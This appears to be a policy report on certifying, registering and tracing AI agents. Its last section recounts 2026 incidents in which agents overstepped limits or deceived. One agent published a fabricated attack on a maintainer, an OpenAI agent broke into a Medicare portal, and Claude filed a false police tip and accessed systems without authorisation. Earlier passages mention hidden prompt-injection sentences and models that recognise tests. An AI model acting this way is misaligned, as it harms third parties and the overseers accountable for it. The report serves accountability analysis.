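In the worked example, a trading agent normally responds in 200 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 15. The tolerance is three standard deviations, or 45 milliseconds. When the response time rises to 280 milliseconds, the 80-millisecond difference triggers an alert, and the owner withdraws the agent's permission to trade. A rise to 230 milliseconds would not have triggered an alert because it is within the tolerance.

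Ramil and colleagues offer a proof that the method detects a swapped model, but the proof assumes that the swap moves at least one figure beyond its tolerance. How often real swaps would do this has to be tested, and they report no experiment. They acknowledge that a careful attacker can stay within every tolerance and that a slow network can cause false alarms. A longer observation period makes the figures less noisy but delays detection.

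The fingerprint also detects change rather than harm. If an agent had overbooked since its first day, overbooking would be part of its baseline. Even a harmful change could be missed, because forty bookings in one afternoon might barely affect a 30-day average response time. The travel company would learn more by tracking rooms booked per customer.

### A claim that one failure can disprove

A benchmark score of 0.785 is consistent with almost any single mistake, so the forty bookings would not show that the score was wrong. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft for the financial industry, calls for certificates to contain claims that can be proved wrong. Hsu formerly ran the US regulator of national banks.

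A Profile covers one deployed agent, including its model, instructions, tools and permissions. It claims that the agent functions reliably within a stated boundary, which the paper writes as

*S*(*D*) = (*T*, *O*, *A*⁺, *A*⁻, *C*)

where *D* is the deployed agent. The travel company could fill in the terms like this:

| Term | Meaning | Possible entry for the booking assistant |
|---|---|---|
| *T*, autonomy tier | How much the agent does without a person, from T0 to T4 | T2: it carries out several steps, but the customer approves every booking |
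| *O*, operational design domain | The setting in which the claim applies | Hotel bookings for private customers in Europe |
| *A*⁺, permitted actions | What the agent may do | Search for rooms, and book one room per approval |
| *A*⁻, prohibited actions | What it must never do | Change a customer's account, or create sub-agents |
| *C*, control envelope | The safeguards around the agent | A spending cap, a log of every tool call and a way to interrupt the agent |

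Each entry in a Profile determines which tests apply. The claim about permitted actions fails if the software would let the agent do something outside the list, and the claim about safeguards fails if a documented control isn't actually running. A Profile also has minimum requirements, called floors. If the agent misses one, the issuer can't issue the Profile, however good the agent's average performance. For example, a high score for lateral thinking couldn't compensate for an unauthorised payment.

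An agent's autonomy tier depends on how people supervise it as well as on its software. At T2 a person approves every material action, but consent fatigue can lead people to approve actions without checking them. Hsu and colleagues would therefore examine how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject a proposal. Testers could also insert harmless but wrong proposals, intercept them before they take effect, and count how many the reviewers catch. If reviewers approve everything by reflex, the agent belongs in T3, regardless of its settings.

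If the travel company had published such a Profile, forty bookings on a single approval would have disproved it. The hotel could have pointed to the entry that was wrong, and the company would have had to explain whether the spending cap, the approval step or the tests had failed. A bounded claim is therefore more useful for accountability than a general score, even if it did not prevent the bookings.

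The boundary also limits what the hotel can infer. A Profile for private customers does not cover a company booking rooms for a conference. Hsu and colleagues' examples, a coding agent and an agent that sorts alerts about financial crime, each come with a long list of what the claim does not cover. A reader who knows only that the agent has a Profile could easily assume it covers far more than anyone tested.

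### Who tests, and who pays

The same Profile can rest on weaker or stronger evidence. At Level 1, the operator compiles it from its own documents and settings without running the agent. At Level 2, the operator tests the agent, and at Level 3 an independent assessor repeats the tests. If the evidence is stronger for some parts of the boundary than for others, the overall level is that of the weakest part. Levels 1 and 2 are cheap and will probably be the most common, but a hotel dealing with an unfamiliar company would have the most reason to want Level 3. Hsu and colleagues have not yet settled who would qualify as an assessor or which conflicts of interest would rule one out.

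The other designs have similar gaps. Xu and colleagues assume the issuer is honest. In the ABCD framework, the agent signs records of its own performance. The signature shows where the figures came from, but not that the operator measured them correctly.

AIUC-1, a commercial scheme already in use, connects certification to insurance. A start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), owns the scheme. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* describes a framework of more than 50 controls, with annual audits and quarterly technical tests. AIUC conducts the tests, while an auditor collects evidence and writes the report.

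AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, submitted to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, illustrates the method with an agent that might issue an unauthorised refund or call the wrong payment tool. The evidence would include settings that restrict the agent's tools, transaction limits and records of tool calls. A tester would then try to make the agent take unauthorised actions and access restricted data. The institution that deploys the agent, not the tester, would decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

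AIUC sells liability insurance to companies that supply agents and to their customers. According to Reinsurance News, its price and availability depend on the audit results. Kvist, one of AIUC's founders, argued in an interview with Fortune (2025) that insurance can encourage safer agents where regulation is hard to get right and voluntary commitments are weakening.

Zeltser is more sceptical, because AIUC writes the framework, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. The supplier chooses its auditor and decides which agent and tools the audit covers. Zeltser compares this with credit rating agencies, which were paid by the companies they rated and whose inflated ratings contributed to the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that their company would bear the losses if certified agents failed.

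That is a good reply for losses that lead to insurance claims, but a weaker one for small or scattered harms. If forty false bookings cost the hotel a weekend's trade and the hotel decides not to sue, the insurer loses no money and learns nothing from the incident. A liability policy could still help the hotel by giving it someone able to pay for its losses.

| Design | What is tested | Who tests | How long the result holds |
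|---|---|---|---|
| Runtime check (Chan, Kolt and colleagues) | One instance's history, for prompt injection | The operator or an auditor | No set period; the next input may change the picture |
| AgentDID (Xu and colleagues) | Benchmark performance, then a short live task | The issuer, then the relying service | Until an expiry date of unspecified length; the live result covers that moment |
| ABCD fingerprint (Ramil and colleagues) | Changes in figures from ordinary work | The platform on which the agent works, in the worked example | A moving period, such as 30 days |
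| Reliability Profile (Hsu and colleagues) | Limits and safeguards of one deployed agent | The operator or an independent assessor | One month in both examples, or until a material change |
| AIUC-1 (Zeltser) | Controls, and resistance to attempted misuse | AIUC and an auditor the supplier chooses | 12 months, with tests at least every three |

Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a supplier's guide, gives the 12-month figure and adds that the certificate stays valid only if the quarterly tests continue. Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

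### When the tested agent no longer exists

A month and a year are both long periods for software that an operator can change in an afternoon. The Box Commons, Hsu and colleagues, and AIUC all propose certifying the whole configuration rather than the model alone, and reassessing an agent after important changes.

A signed manifest of the agent's parts would let the hotel check whether the configuration still matched the tested one. But AIUC's list of important changes includes some that no digest would reveal, such as new kinds of customer, a larger scale of use and new threats. Suppose the travel company opens its assistant to business travellers, who often book for groups. The software is unchanged, but requests for many rooms are now normal, and nobody has tested whether the assistant can tell a real group booking from a mistake.

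AIUC generally prefers to retest only what a change affects, if the institution can show that the rest is unaffected. This is reasonable for a spending cap, which a programmer can isolate, but riskier for a language model's instructions, since one new sentence may change how the model interprets all the others.

Retesting still depends on the operator reporting changes. Hsu and colleagues mention an alternative in which a Profile lapses after a fixed number of days unless someone reasserts or retests it. An operator that forgot about a change could still renew an outdated certificate, but it would have to make a new statement in its own name each time.

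Frequent testing becomes impractical for organisations with thousands of agents. The bank BNY reports that 20,000 employees are building agents on its internal platform. Hsu and colleagues would give such a platform its own Profile, which sets a ceiling on what any agent built there can do. The agents would inherit the platform's tested controls. This saves a lot of work, but a single breach of the ceiling would void every Profile that depends on it.

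### What 300 clean trials can show

Hsu and colleagues leave open how often an assessor should repeat a test. A short calculation gives a sense of the numbers involved. Suppose an agent fails each action with probability *p*, and that one trial has no effect on the next. Its chance of passing *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 300 trials, this chance falls to 5% when

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

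An agent with a failure rate above about 1% would have had less than a 5% chance of passing all 300 trials, so statisticians call 1% the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. If the agent takes 10,000 actions a day, a 1% failure rate means about 100 failures a day. The agent may be much more reliable than that, but the test cannot rule out a failure rate that high.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows at 10,000 actions a day |
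|---|---|---|
| 300 | About 1% | About 100 a day |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% | About 10 a day |
| 30,000 | About 0.01% | About one a day |
| 300,000 | About 0.001% | About one every ten days |

One failure in the 300 trials would raise the bound to about 1.6%. Even after the longest test in the table, an assessor could not promise fewer than 36 failures a year.

These figures are also valid only if the trials resemble real work. Three hundred attempts at the same booking mostly show how well an assistant handles that booking. Failures in real use may also come in clusters. An assistant could work perfectly for months, then get thousands of bookings wrong in a day because a hotel chain redesigned its website.

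The calculation counts all failures equally, even though a hundred misspelt names a day would be a nuisance and a hundred orders for forty rooms could close the hotel. Tests of this size are good at ruling out common faults, but a limit on the number of rooms per order protects against rare and expensive ones better than another thousand trials would.

### Attackers and agents that recognise tests

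The upper bound does not apply when an attacker chooses the agent's input. An agent that fails one ordinary request in a million might fail every time on a particular sentence hidden in a web page. An attacker can try many sentences in private, find one that works and use it repeatedly. Hsu and colleagues include hostile inputs and hidden instructions among their test scenarios, and AIUC also calls for adversarial tests. An agent that passes has resisted the attacks the testers thought of. That result is useful, but less so as attackers find new methods.

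Operators can also prepare an agent for a test they know in advance. To prevent this, Hsu and colleagues propose a separate benchmark in which an independent assessor uses a hidden and regularly changing set of scenarios. All agents would take it in the same simulated environment so that a bank could compare them. However, no agent works in that environment, and an agent's results there may not carry over to the operator's own systems.

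Secrecy may not be enough if a model can recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Hsu and colleagues list this among the unsolved problems in benchmark design. A spending cap outside the model's control works the same way whether or not the model is being tested, so the hotel can rely more safely on evidence that the cap works than on evidence that the model behaved well.

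## Who would keep a registry of agents, and what would it record?

When the hotel first deals with an agent, even a well-tested one, it needs somewhere to look up who runs the agent, whether anyone has complained about it and who is accountable for it. A registry is a maintained list that links agents' identifiers to information about them or to the parties responsible.

People use "registry" for three different things. A directory helps others find agents and their keys. A conduct record lists what agents have done wrong. An official register, usually backed by a public authority, names a person or company that must answer for an agent. Operators are willing to write their own directory entries because they want websites to recognise them. Few will report their own failures, so a conduct record needs reports from other people. An official register needs someone to check legal names.

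### Directories of agents and their keys

Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier (2026), in *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth*, describe a directory to accompany Web Bot Auth, the scheme for signing agents' web requests. The operator publishes a Signature Agent Card, a short file about its agent, at a web address. A registry is then a plain list of such addresses, which anyone may host. The travel company's card could include these fields:

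| Field | Possible entry | What the hotel can check |
|---|---|---|
| `client_id` | The web address of the card | It must exactly match the address where the hotel found the card |
| `client_name` | Travel Assistant | Nothing |
| `contacts` | An email address for complaints | Whether anyone replies |
| `jwks_uri` | The address of the company's public keys | Whether the agent's signatures match one of the keys |
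| `trigger` | `fetcher`, meaning that a user starts each request | Nothing |
| `rate-expectation` | Ten requests a second on average, 100 at most | Its own server logs |

Almost every field is optional, and none is meant for a legal name or company number. Guerreiro and colleagues warn that malicious actors may enter someone else's details. As with a signed request, the checks lead to a web address rather than to a company. The card also describes the service as a whole, so all thousand copies of the assistant share it. The most useful field for the forty bookings is probably the complaints address, provided somebody reads the messages sent there.

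The keeper of a list can remove an entry and send a signed notice to websites that subscribe. Removal from one list has no effect on any other.

The Agent Name Service (ANS) checks applicants more strictly. *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026), submitted to the IETF, describes a design in which a Registration Authority first confirms that the applicant controls a domain name. It then issues two certificates, an ordinary one for the server and another that ties the agent's name to a particular version. It also records every event in the agent's lifecycle in an append-only log. Like a log of software releases, this would show which version was registered on a given day but not which version was running.

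GoDaddy's *Building Trust at Internet Scale* (2025) announced a registry and Registration Authority of this kind. Huang's *Analysis of Agent Name Service Frameworks* dates the first public test release to November 2025. GoDaddy is the world's largest domain name registrar, so it has a commercial interest in a system that gives every agent a domain. The IETF draft was an independent submission, with a stated expiry date of 15 October 2026.

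### A record of past incidents

The hotel could not learn from a directory that the same assistant had overbooked another hotel last month. To provide that history, Chan, Kolt and colleagues would link each agent's ID to a database of incidents. An entry could concern one instance, one user, or one version of a system, or something narrower, such as all incidents involving hospitals and a particular version of GPT-4. The record of an instance that lasts only for a ten-minute chat would nearly always be empty. The researchers suggest starting with records for whole systems and adding them for single instances if future agents run for long enough.

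The choice of level affects who gets blamed. If the hotel files the forty bookings under the model version, every company that uses the model is blamed for what may be one company's faulty retry rule. If it files them under the user, an innocent customer may be blamed. The hotel usually can't know which level is right when it complains, so the keeper would need to be able to move an entry after an investigation.

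In the basic version, the operator supplies the link to the database. Services, users and other agents would see it when they dealt with the instance, and auditors or regulators could obtain it separately. Chan, Kolt and colleagues suggest regular audits to catch inaccurate information in IDs, but they do not explain how anyone would check an incident report before adding it. An operator that chose its own database would have a reason to pick one with lenient reporting rules. If anyone could file reports, a competitor could invent them. An outside keeper could ask for the agent's signed requests, which would at least show that the agent had visited the hotel. It could also publish the operator's reply beside the complaint.

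Users could also escape a bad record. Chan, Kolt and colleagues propose that a saved conversation keep its ID when the user reloads it, so that earlier incidents remain attached to it. But the user could paste the old messages into a new conversation and start with a clean record. To detect this, the operator would have to compare what the user had typed in different sessions, which the researchers think may be appropriate only where the stakes are high.

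### Registers with legal force

The *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026), a discussion draft from June, would create an official US register. Warner introduced the bill on 21 July as S. 5051, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reported that it was pending before the Senate commerce committee.

Under the June draft, a company that offers agents to consumers would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, before its agents could use dedicated interfaces at large online platforms. Large platforms are those with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers. The FTC could let providers register by declaring that they meet its terms (self-attestation). The FTC or a recognised certification body would then have 180 days to evaluate the registration, but the draft does not clearly require agents to wait for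 the result. If a provider's agent breached its duties, for instance by acting against its user's directions, the FTC could remove the provider from the register, and platforms could then refuse its agents.

The registration provisions do not specify what an entry must contain or who may read it. Providers register, rather than individual agents, so the register could identify the travel company but not the instance that made the bookings. The agent would have to record its actions in real time, but for its user, not for the hotel. The draft also lets the user have records deleted, so a customer who did order forty rooms could remove some of the evidence.

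The hotel's own website has far fewer than 50 million customers, so the bill would help only if the agent booked through a large platform. Davis Wright Tremaine also notes that the bill does not address agents that control a user's browser and act as the user.

Vietnam's AI law took effect on 1 March 2026, but it requires registration of high-risk AI systems rather than agents as such, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Law on Artificial Intelligence including registration requirement enters into force*. The European Union's AI register records that a system exists and who provides it, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026).

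China is considering a broader design. Guidelines that three government bodies issued in May 2026 propose to "explore" agent registration platforms, as translated in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*. The platforms would manage agents' digital identities, let people search for agents, hold declarations of what each agent can do, and support inquiries about developers and compliance certificates. The guidelines separately provide for compulsory filing in sensitive sectors and leave everyday and office uses mainly to self-assessment, information reporting and platform rules. In June, China's standards agency announced seven guidance documents on connecting agents, partly to address weak traceability and identity management, according to SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization*.

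A register might also attract operators without compelling them. *Agents, Inc* (Werbach, 2026) proposes three levels of registration. Basic registration gives an agent a unique identifier. Standard registration records attributes such as the agent's function, responsible deployer, data permissions and degree of autonomy, and gives the deployer legal protections in return. Full registration requires an agreed way to resolve disputes and a surety bond, which is money or a guarantee set aside to pay claims. If the travel company had gone out of business, a bond would be more useful to the hotel than a name. However, a fraudster would have little reason to register voluntarily.

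*Law at the Speed of AI* describes a register that ties each agent to a legal person and to the documents that define its authority. If the travel company's entry allowed one room per approval, the hotel would know that the agent had exceeded its limit and whom to contact.

### Making fake identities expensive

A registry that doesn't verify applicants' claims can fill up with fake identities. In a Sybil attack, one person creates many identities to look like many independent parties. *Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) tries to make this expensive by tying each identity to a security chip or similar device that holds a key certified by its manufacturer, as in hardware attestation. The agent proves that it has the device, and the registry checks that nobody has already registered the same key, so in principle each identity requires a separate device.

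The design is a federation of three tiers, modelled on the domain name system. A governance authority sets policy, registry operators keep the databases, and competing registrars check security devices and issue login tokens. Agents without such a device can join at a lower level of trust. The draft is an individual submission to the IETF, not a standard, with a stated expiry date of 24 November 2026. Drake works at 1id.com, which the draft lists as an implementation.

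If a suitable device cost $30, a thousand identities would cost $30,000. That might ruin a spammer who earns a few cents per message, but not a fraudster who expects to steal thousands of dollars with each identity. The draft also accepts virtual security chips, which cloud companies create in software. With those, the limit on how many identities someone can get depends on the cloud company rather than on the price of hardware.

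Drake calls the registry "a birth certificate office, not a police department". It would never revoke an identity, although it could disable the link to a lost or compromised device. Other organisations would judge the agent's conduct. Because a human operator is optional, the hotel could recognise an agent for years without learning of any person or company that could pay for forty rooms.

| Design | What an entry records | Check before entry | Keeper | Who may read it |
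|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature Agent Card (Guerreiro and colleagues) | The address of a card, or the card itself | None required; readers check addresses and signatures | Anyone | The public, or only readers the keeper admits |
| Agent Name Service (Courtney and colleagues) | Domain, version, certificates and their history | Control of the domain | A Registration Authority, such as GoDaddy's | Anyone, through GoDaddy's search page |
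| Incident database (Chan, Kolt and colleagues) | Incidents by system, instance or user | Not specified | The operator links to it; the keeper could be someone else | Parties dealing with the agent, and perhaps auditors and regulators |
| AI AGENT Act (Office of Senator Mark Warner) | The provider; other contents not specified | Self-attestation if the FTC allows it, with an evaluation within 180 days | FTC | Not specified |
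| Hardware-anchored identity (Drake) | Permanent identifier, device and level of trust | A device not yet registered, except at the lowest level | Accredited registry operators | Services that receive the agent's token, plus a lookup service |

### Why aircraft are easier to register

Chan, Kolt and colleagues model agent IDs on aircraft tail numbers, which work partly because aircraft are large, expensive and scarce. A national authority can keep a file on each one, and an inspector can walk up to an aircraft and compare the number on its tail with the serial number on its frame. The register also lists an owner. Airlines often lease their aircraft, so the owner may not be the company flying them, but a contract will show which company is.

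Agents meet none of these conditions. Drake estimates that tens of millions were running on the public internet by early 2026, and a user can start another in seconds. An inspector can catch a real tail number painted on a second aircraft by checking the serial number on its frame, but an agent has no frame, and a copy made with its signing key may be identical to the original. An agent also has no single owner to record, since one company trained the model, another wrote the instructions and a customer set the task.

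The comparison suits robots better. In June 2026, Beijing launched a platform that can give each humanoid robot an identity from manufacture to recycling, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *China's First Full-Lifecycle Management Service Platform for Humanoid Robots Launched in Beijing* (2026).

For software agents, registering the operator seems more practical than registering each instance. There are far fewer operators, and an authority can check a company's name against existing records. The operator would then number its own instances, and the hotel would quote the number when it complained. This relies on the operator to keep good logs. It also works less well for people who run agents at home, because no company register lists them.

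### Gatekeepers and home-run agents

A registry's keeper may be able to stop an agent from working by leaving it off the list. Cloudflare already requires operators to register their keys before it treats their traffic as verified. Guerreiro and colleagues reduce this risk by letting anyone publish a list and letting operators send their cards directly to websites. But a list matters only if websites use it, and many will use whichever one their traffic-filtering company provides. An open format makes it easier to switch keepers, but a small keeper would still have to attract customers.

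The AI AGENT Act's remedy is to regulate the platforms. Under the June draft, a platform that refused an agent on privacy or security grounds would have to report its reasons to the FTC and give the agent's provider time, provisionally 14 days, to fix the problem. The provider could also appeal to the FTC.

That would make the FTC a gatekeeper too. In *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, Goodman (2026) points out that the Supreme Court has upheld the president's power to dismiss the heads of independent agencies, and thinks the registration requirement may assume the FTC is more independent than it is. An administration could find reasons to remove a provider it disliked from the registry. Clear grounds for removal and a quick appeal to a court would make this harder.

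Another approach is to have no central registry. KYA-OS, a framework for agent identity, lets organisations verify each other's agents and permissions without prior arrangement, according to the Decentralized Identity Foundation's *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS* (2026). No single registry keeper can then shut an agent out. But if the hotel wants a verified legal name, it still has to decide which issuers to trust, and most hotels would probably get a list of them from someone else.

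People who run their own agents have no operator to handle registration for them. The June draft counts them as providers, so a person with an agent on a home computer would have to register with the FTC before the agent could use a large platform's interface. Chan, Kolt and colleagues warn that requirements like this could lock them out of services or force them to use a company's agent instead.

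Their suggested model is Let's Encrypt, which issues website certificates for free. The website's software requests a certificate, proves it controls the domain by answering an automated challenge, and installs the result. A similar service could work with the programs people use to run agents, so a home user would get an ID without filling in a form. The Agent Name Service already uses the same protocol, ACME, to check domains.

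Free issuance makes it much easier for home users to take part, but it doesn't make anyone accountable, since a fraudster can control a domain too. It can be reconciled with Drake's aim of making identities costly, because an honest home user needs only one identity, while a spammer needs thousands. Many home users already own a computer with a suitable chip and would pay nothing extra. Neither method stops a fraudster who needs only one identity, so a service that could lose a lot of money still has a reason to ask for a verified name.

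Services could also require registration only where the stakes are high, as Chan, Kolt and colleagues advise for IDs. A hotel could let any agent search for rooms, accept a single prepaid booking from an unregistered one, and require a registered party for a group booking. It would have to count the total booked over a day or a week, because an agent could otherwise avoid the requirement by making forty separate one-room bookings.

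### What a registry reveals about users

A list of companies and their keys contains little private information, but websites may reveal more when they consult it. If the hotel asks the keeper about each agent as it arrives, the keeper learns which agents visit which hotels. The keeper learns almost nothing if the hotel instead downloads the whole list once a day. Guerreiro and colleagues advise keepers to treat their access logs as sensitive, although the draft's privacy section is still unfinished.

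Conduct records carry a greater risk. A government could force an operator to say whose agent was involved in an incident. The times and details in an incident report could also help someone identify the user, as Chan, Kolt and colleagues acknowledge. They also expect pressure to add more information about users if it seems to predict fraud, which might lead services to rank users and refuse some of them unfairly. They compare this with software for detecting toxic language, which can be biased against African American English.

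A registry can avoid much of this by recording companies rather than their customers. For home users, it could publish a pseudonym and keep the name sealed until a court asks for it. Drake's separation of identity from behaviour also helps, since the office that issues identifiers would not hold a file on what each agent does. But a permanent identifier makes it easier for everyone else to build such a file, and under this design an agent keeps its reputation forever. That is harsh on a home user whose agent once overbooked a hotel because of a bug. An incident database could instead delete minor entries after a fixed period and keep serious ones for as long as a claim is possible.

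## Would a credential have traced real incidents to someone responsible?

A registry is useful only to someone who has noticed a problem and has an identifier to look up. In three incidents in 2026, the people affected hadn't noticed the problem, had no identifier, or both. An unknown person's agent published an attack on a volunteer programmer in February, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website in June, and an Anthropic model sent a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police in July.

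Tracing can fail because the affected party doesn't notice the incident, because they notice it but can't find out who is responsible, or because the operator knows what its agent did and doesn't tell them. Credentials mainly help with the second problem, identifying who is responsible.

### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python charting library downloaded about 130 million times a month. Maintainers decide which code changes to accept, and matplotlib requires a human who understands the change to be involved in each one. Willison (2026) describes how an account called crabby-rathbun proposed a small speed improvement on GitHub, where matplotlib's developers share code. Shambaugh closed the request because the account belonged to an AI agent, which called itself MJ Rathbun. The agent replied with a link to a blog post attacking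 him.

Shambaugh gives his account in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), which the AI Incident Database reproduces. He says the agent went through his past contributions and searched the web for personal information, then accused him of prejudice and insecurity and presented invented details as fact.

Shambaugh learned of the attack within about a day and knew the account's name, but he couldn't trace it to a person. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that people install on their own computers and connect to commercial or open models. They don't have to register to set up an agent. Shambaugh concluded that it was impossible to find out whose computer the agent was running on, and asked the operator to contact him, anonymously if they preferred. He wanted to know which model the agent used and what was in SOUL.md, the file that defines an OpenClaw agent's personality.

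When Shambaugh published his second post a day later, nobody had claimed the agent, and it was still active on GitHub. The operator eventually came forward anonymously. According to Longterm Wiki's summary of *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, part four, the operator described a setup that used scheduled tasks and several model providers, with little supervision. This partly explained what had gone wrong, but it gave Shambaugh nobody to hold accountable. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* lists the agent's deployer as unknown.

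"Impossible" is probably too strong. GitHub is likely to have an email address for the account and the network addresses it logged in from, and commercial model providers normally have their customers' payment details. A court could order these companies to disclose them. But each model provider would have had only part of the agent's history, and a volunteer might reasonably decide not to sue over a blog post.

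A signature on the agent's requests would have reached GitHub but not Shambaugh, who sees only what GitHub displays. The signature would have led to a web address that the operator chose and might have registered anonymously. It would have added little to what GitHub already had unless GitHub had required a verified identity for every agent's account, perhaps one kept under seal.

A delegation token could have limited the agent to certain tasks, such as proposing code changes. But an operator who wanted the agent to keep a blog would have had to let it post there, and the token would not have distinguished a harmless post from a hostile one. A behavioural certificate might have let matplotlib turn away untested agents, but matplotlib had already turned this one away, and that rejection set off the attack.

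An attestation of the model and its configuration would have come closest to answering Shambaugh's questions. He thought the operator might have told the agent to retaliate, or the agent might have developed the habit by itself, since OpenClaw lets an agent rewrite its own SOUL.md. A log of that file's digests would show when the file changed but not who changed it. If the operator and the agent signed their edits with different keys, the log could show which of them made each edit, although an operator with both keys on one computer could pass off their own edits as the agent's.

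The distinction is important for deciding how much to blame the operator, though Shambaugh thinks it matters little because the agent was willing to publish the attack either way.

### The Medicare portal

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the Australian incident from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released in November. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one health agency. It then broke into a statistics portal at Services Australia, which runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme.

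The agent retrieved public and non-public data. According to OpenAI, it had found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of the server's program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, personal information or credentials.

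OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of test and training runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia's address for security tip-offs from the public. Staff there saw the message about a day and a half later, and on 15 September they confirmed that the portal was vulnerable. The prime minister's office heard about the incident nine days after the email. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reports that the prime minister complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal the breach.

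Services Australia learned of the breach and the operator's name from the same email, so it never had to search for the operator. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the incident, then at least another 29 to report it.

If OpenAI had signed the agent's requests, OpenAI's address could have been in the portal's logs from the first morning, but nobody at Services Australia had a reason to look. The signature would have been more useful after the email arrived, when Services Australia could have searched its logs for every request from that address and compared them with OpenAI's version of events. That would have given it an independent check on the claim that no patient records were involved.

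This agent probably would not have signed anything. OpenAI signs its ChatGPT agent's requests, but signing is voluntary, and a company that adds it to a public product may not add it to every internal experiment.

Services Australia would have learned even less from the other credentials. An attestation of an unreleased model would have contained a digest that matched nothing public. A certificate for one of OpenAI's public models would not have covered a version without their safeguards. A delegation token could have limited the agent to reading public statistics, but there is no reason to require a token for a page that is open to everyone, and the agent got round the page's normal controls anyway. OpenAI could have made better use of a delegation token, because software that compared the agent's actions with a written permission might have raised an alarm in June.

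An operator's registry entry can give websites an address for complaints, but in this case the operator needed to reach the website, and the email made slow progress. A public body could publish an urgent contact for companies that discover their own agents have broken in, separate from the inbox where anyone can report a suspected weakness.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a model it sells to businesses, to make up and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One of the pages was a police site that asks the public for information about unsolved murders.

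Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that the model filled in the site's form late on 18 July, claiming to recall someone near the scene who matched the description. It asked the police to get in touch but left the name and contact fields blank. The department's system marked the notification email as spam, and no one read it.

Anthropic found the tip on 28 September while reviewing old test records and told the police on 7 October. The police then located it in their own records and called the delay unacceptable. Anthropic says it told them as soon as its technical review was complete. Novaknown objects that the company shut down the test the day it found the tip, so it evidently knew enough to act. That seems right, and a one-line warning would have been easy to send. But 72 of the 81 days had passed before anyone knew there was something to report.

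Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published two days after the call to the police, describes this kind of incident as Claude submitting a sensitive form when it should not have. It does not name the affected organisations, partly at their request, and says Anthropic notified each government agency involved.

An operator signature would have helped more here than in the other two incidents. The form's software could have labelled the tip as coming from an AI company's systems, which would have made a detective suspicious of an eyewitness account. For this to work, the web server would have had to pass the label into the tip record, and the signature would have had to cover the body of the request. A signature that met only the minimum Web Bot Auth requirements would have shown just that Anthropic's software had sent something to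 the site.

The police could not refuse all signed requests, because a real witness might ask an agent to file a tip, and they could not require signatures, because some witnesses want to stay anonymous. A delegation token would have distinguished an agent acting for a witness from one acting on its own. A witness's agent could show that a person had authorised the statement, even under a pseudonym. Claude had no witness to name, because it had made up the task itself.

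An attestation of the model would have identified Claude Haiku 4.5, which any of Anthropic's customers could have been running. It would have led the police to the right company only because Anthropic, the developer, was also the operator. A behavioural certificate would have described how the model performed in an earlier test with different instructions.

A stricter permission would have helped more than any of these. Anthropic had told Claude not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or "submit anything destructive". The last rule left the model to decide what counted as destructive. Software outside the model could have blocked all form submissions, although that would also have blocked harmless ones, such as some search boxes.

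Novaknown also relays a New York Times report that Anthropic's agents sent 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department form, one in May and 19 in August. An official might have taken these for mistakes by 20 unrelated people. The same company's signature on all of them would have revealed a pattern and given the department a reason to call Anthropic while the forms were still arriving. A credential can therefore help detect an agent's repeated mistakes if someone groups the log by sender.

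### Who noticed first

| Incident | When the affected party noticed | When the operator found out | When the affected party learned who ran the agent | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matplotlib | Within about a day | Not public | Never by name | Identification |
| Medicare portal | After OpenAI's email | Within 54 days | After 84 days | Detection, then notification |
| Philadelphia police | After Anthropic told them | After 72 days | After 81 days | Detection, then notification |

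OpenAI and Anthropic were the first to find the last two incidents because they had records of their agents' actions. Finding an incident in such records is still hard. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. An automated search of about 141,000 transcripts found three. It missed a fourth, from January, because it had left out some tests that also had internet access. Anthropic came across the omitted tests in August while gathering transcripts for an outside evaluator. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as serious.

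In all four cases, Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. An operator that believes a test is offline has no reason to give the agent a signing key, so if the agent reaches the internet by accident, its requests are likely to be unsigned. It would be safer to put the key in a gateway that signs every request leaving the company's network, whatever the operator believes about the test. The gateway's log would also alert the operator to the error, because requests from a supposedly offline test should never appear there.

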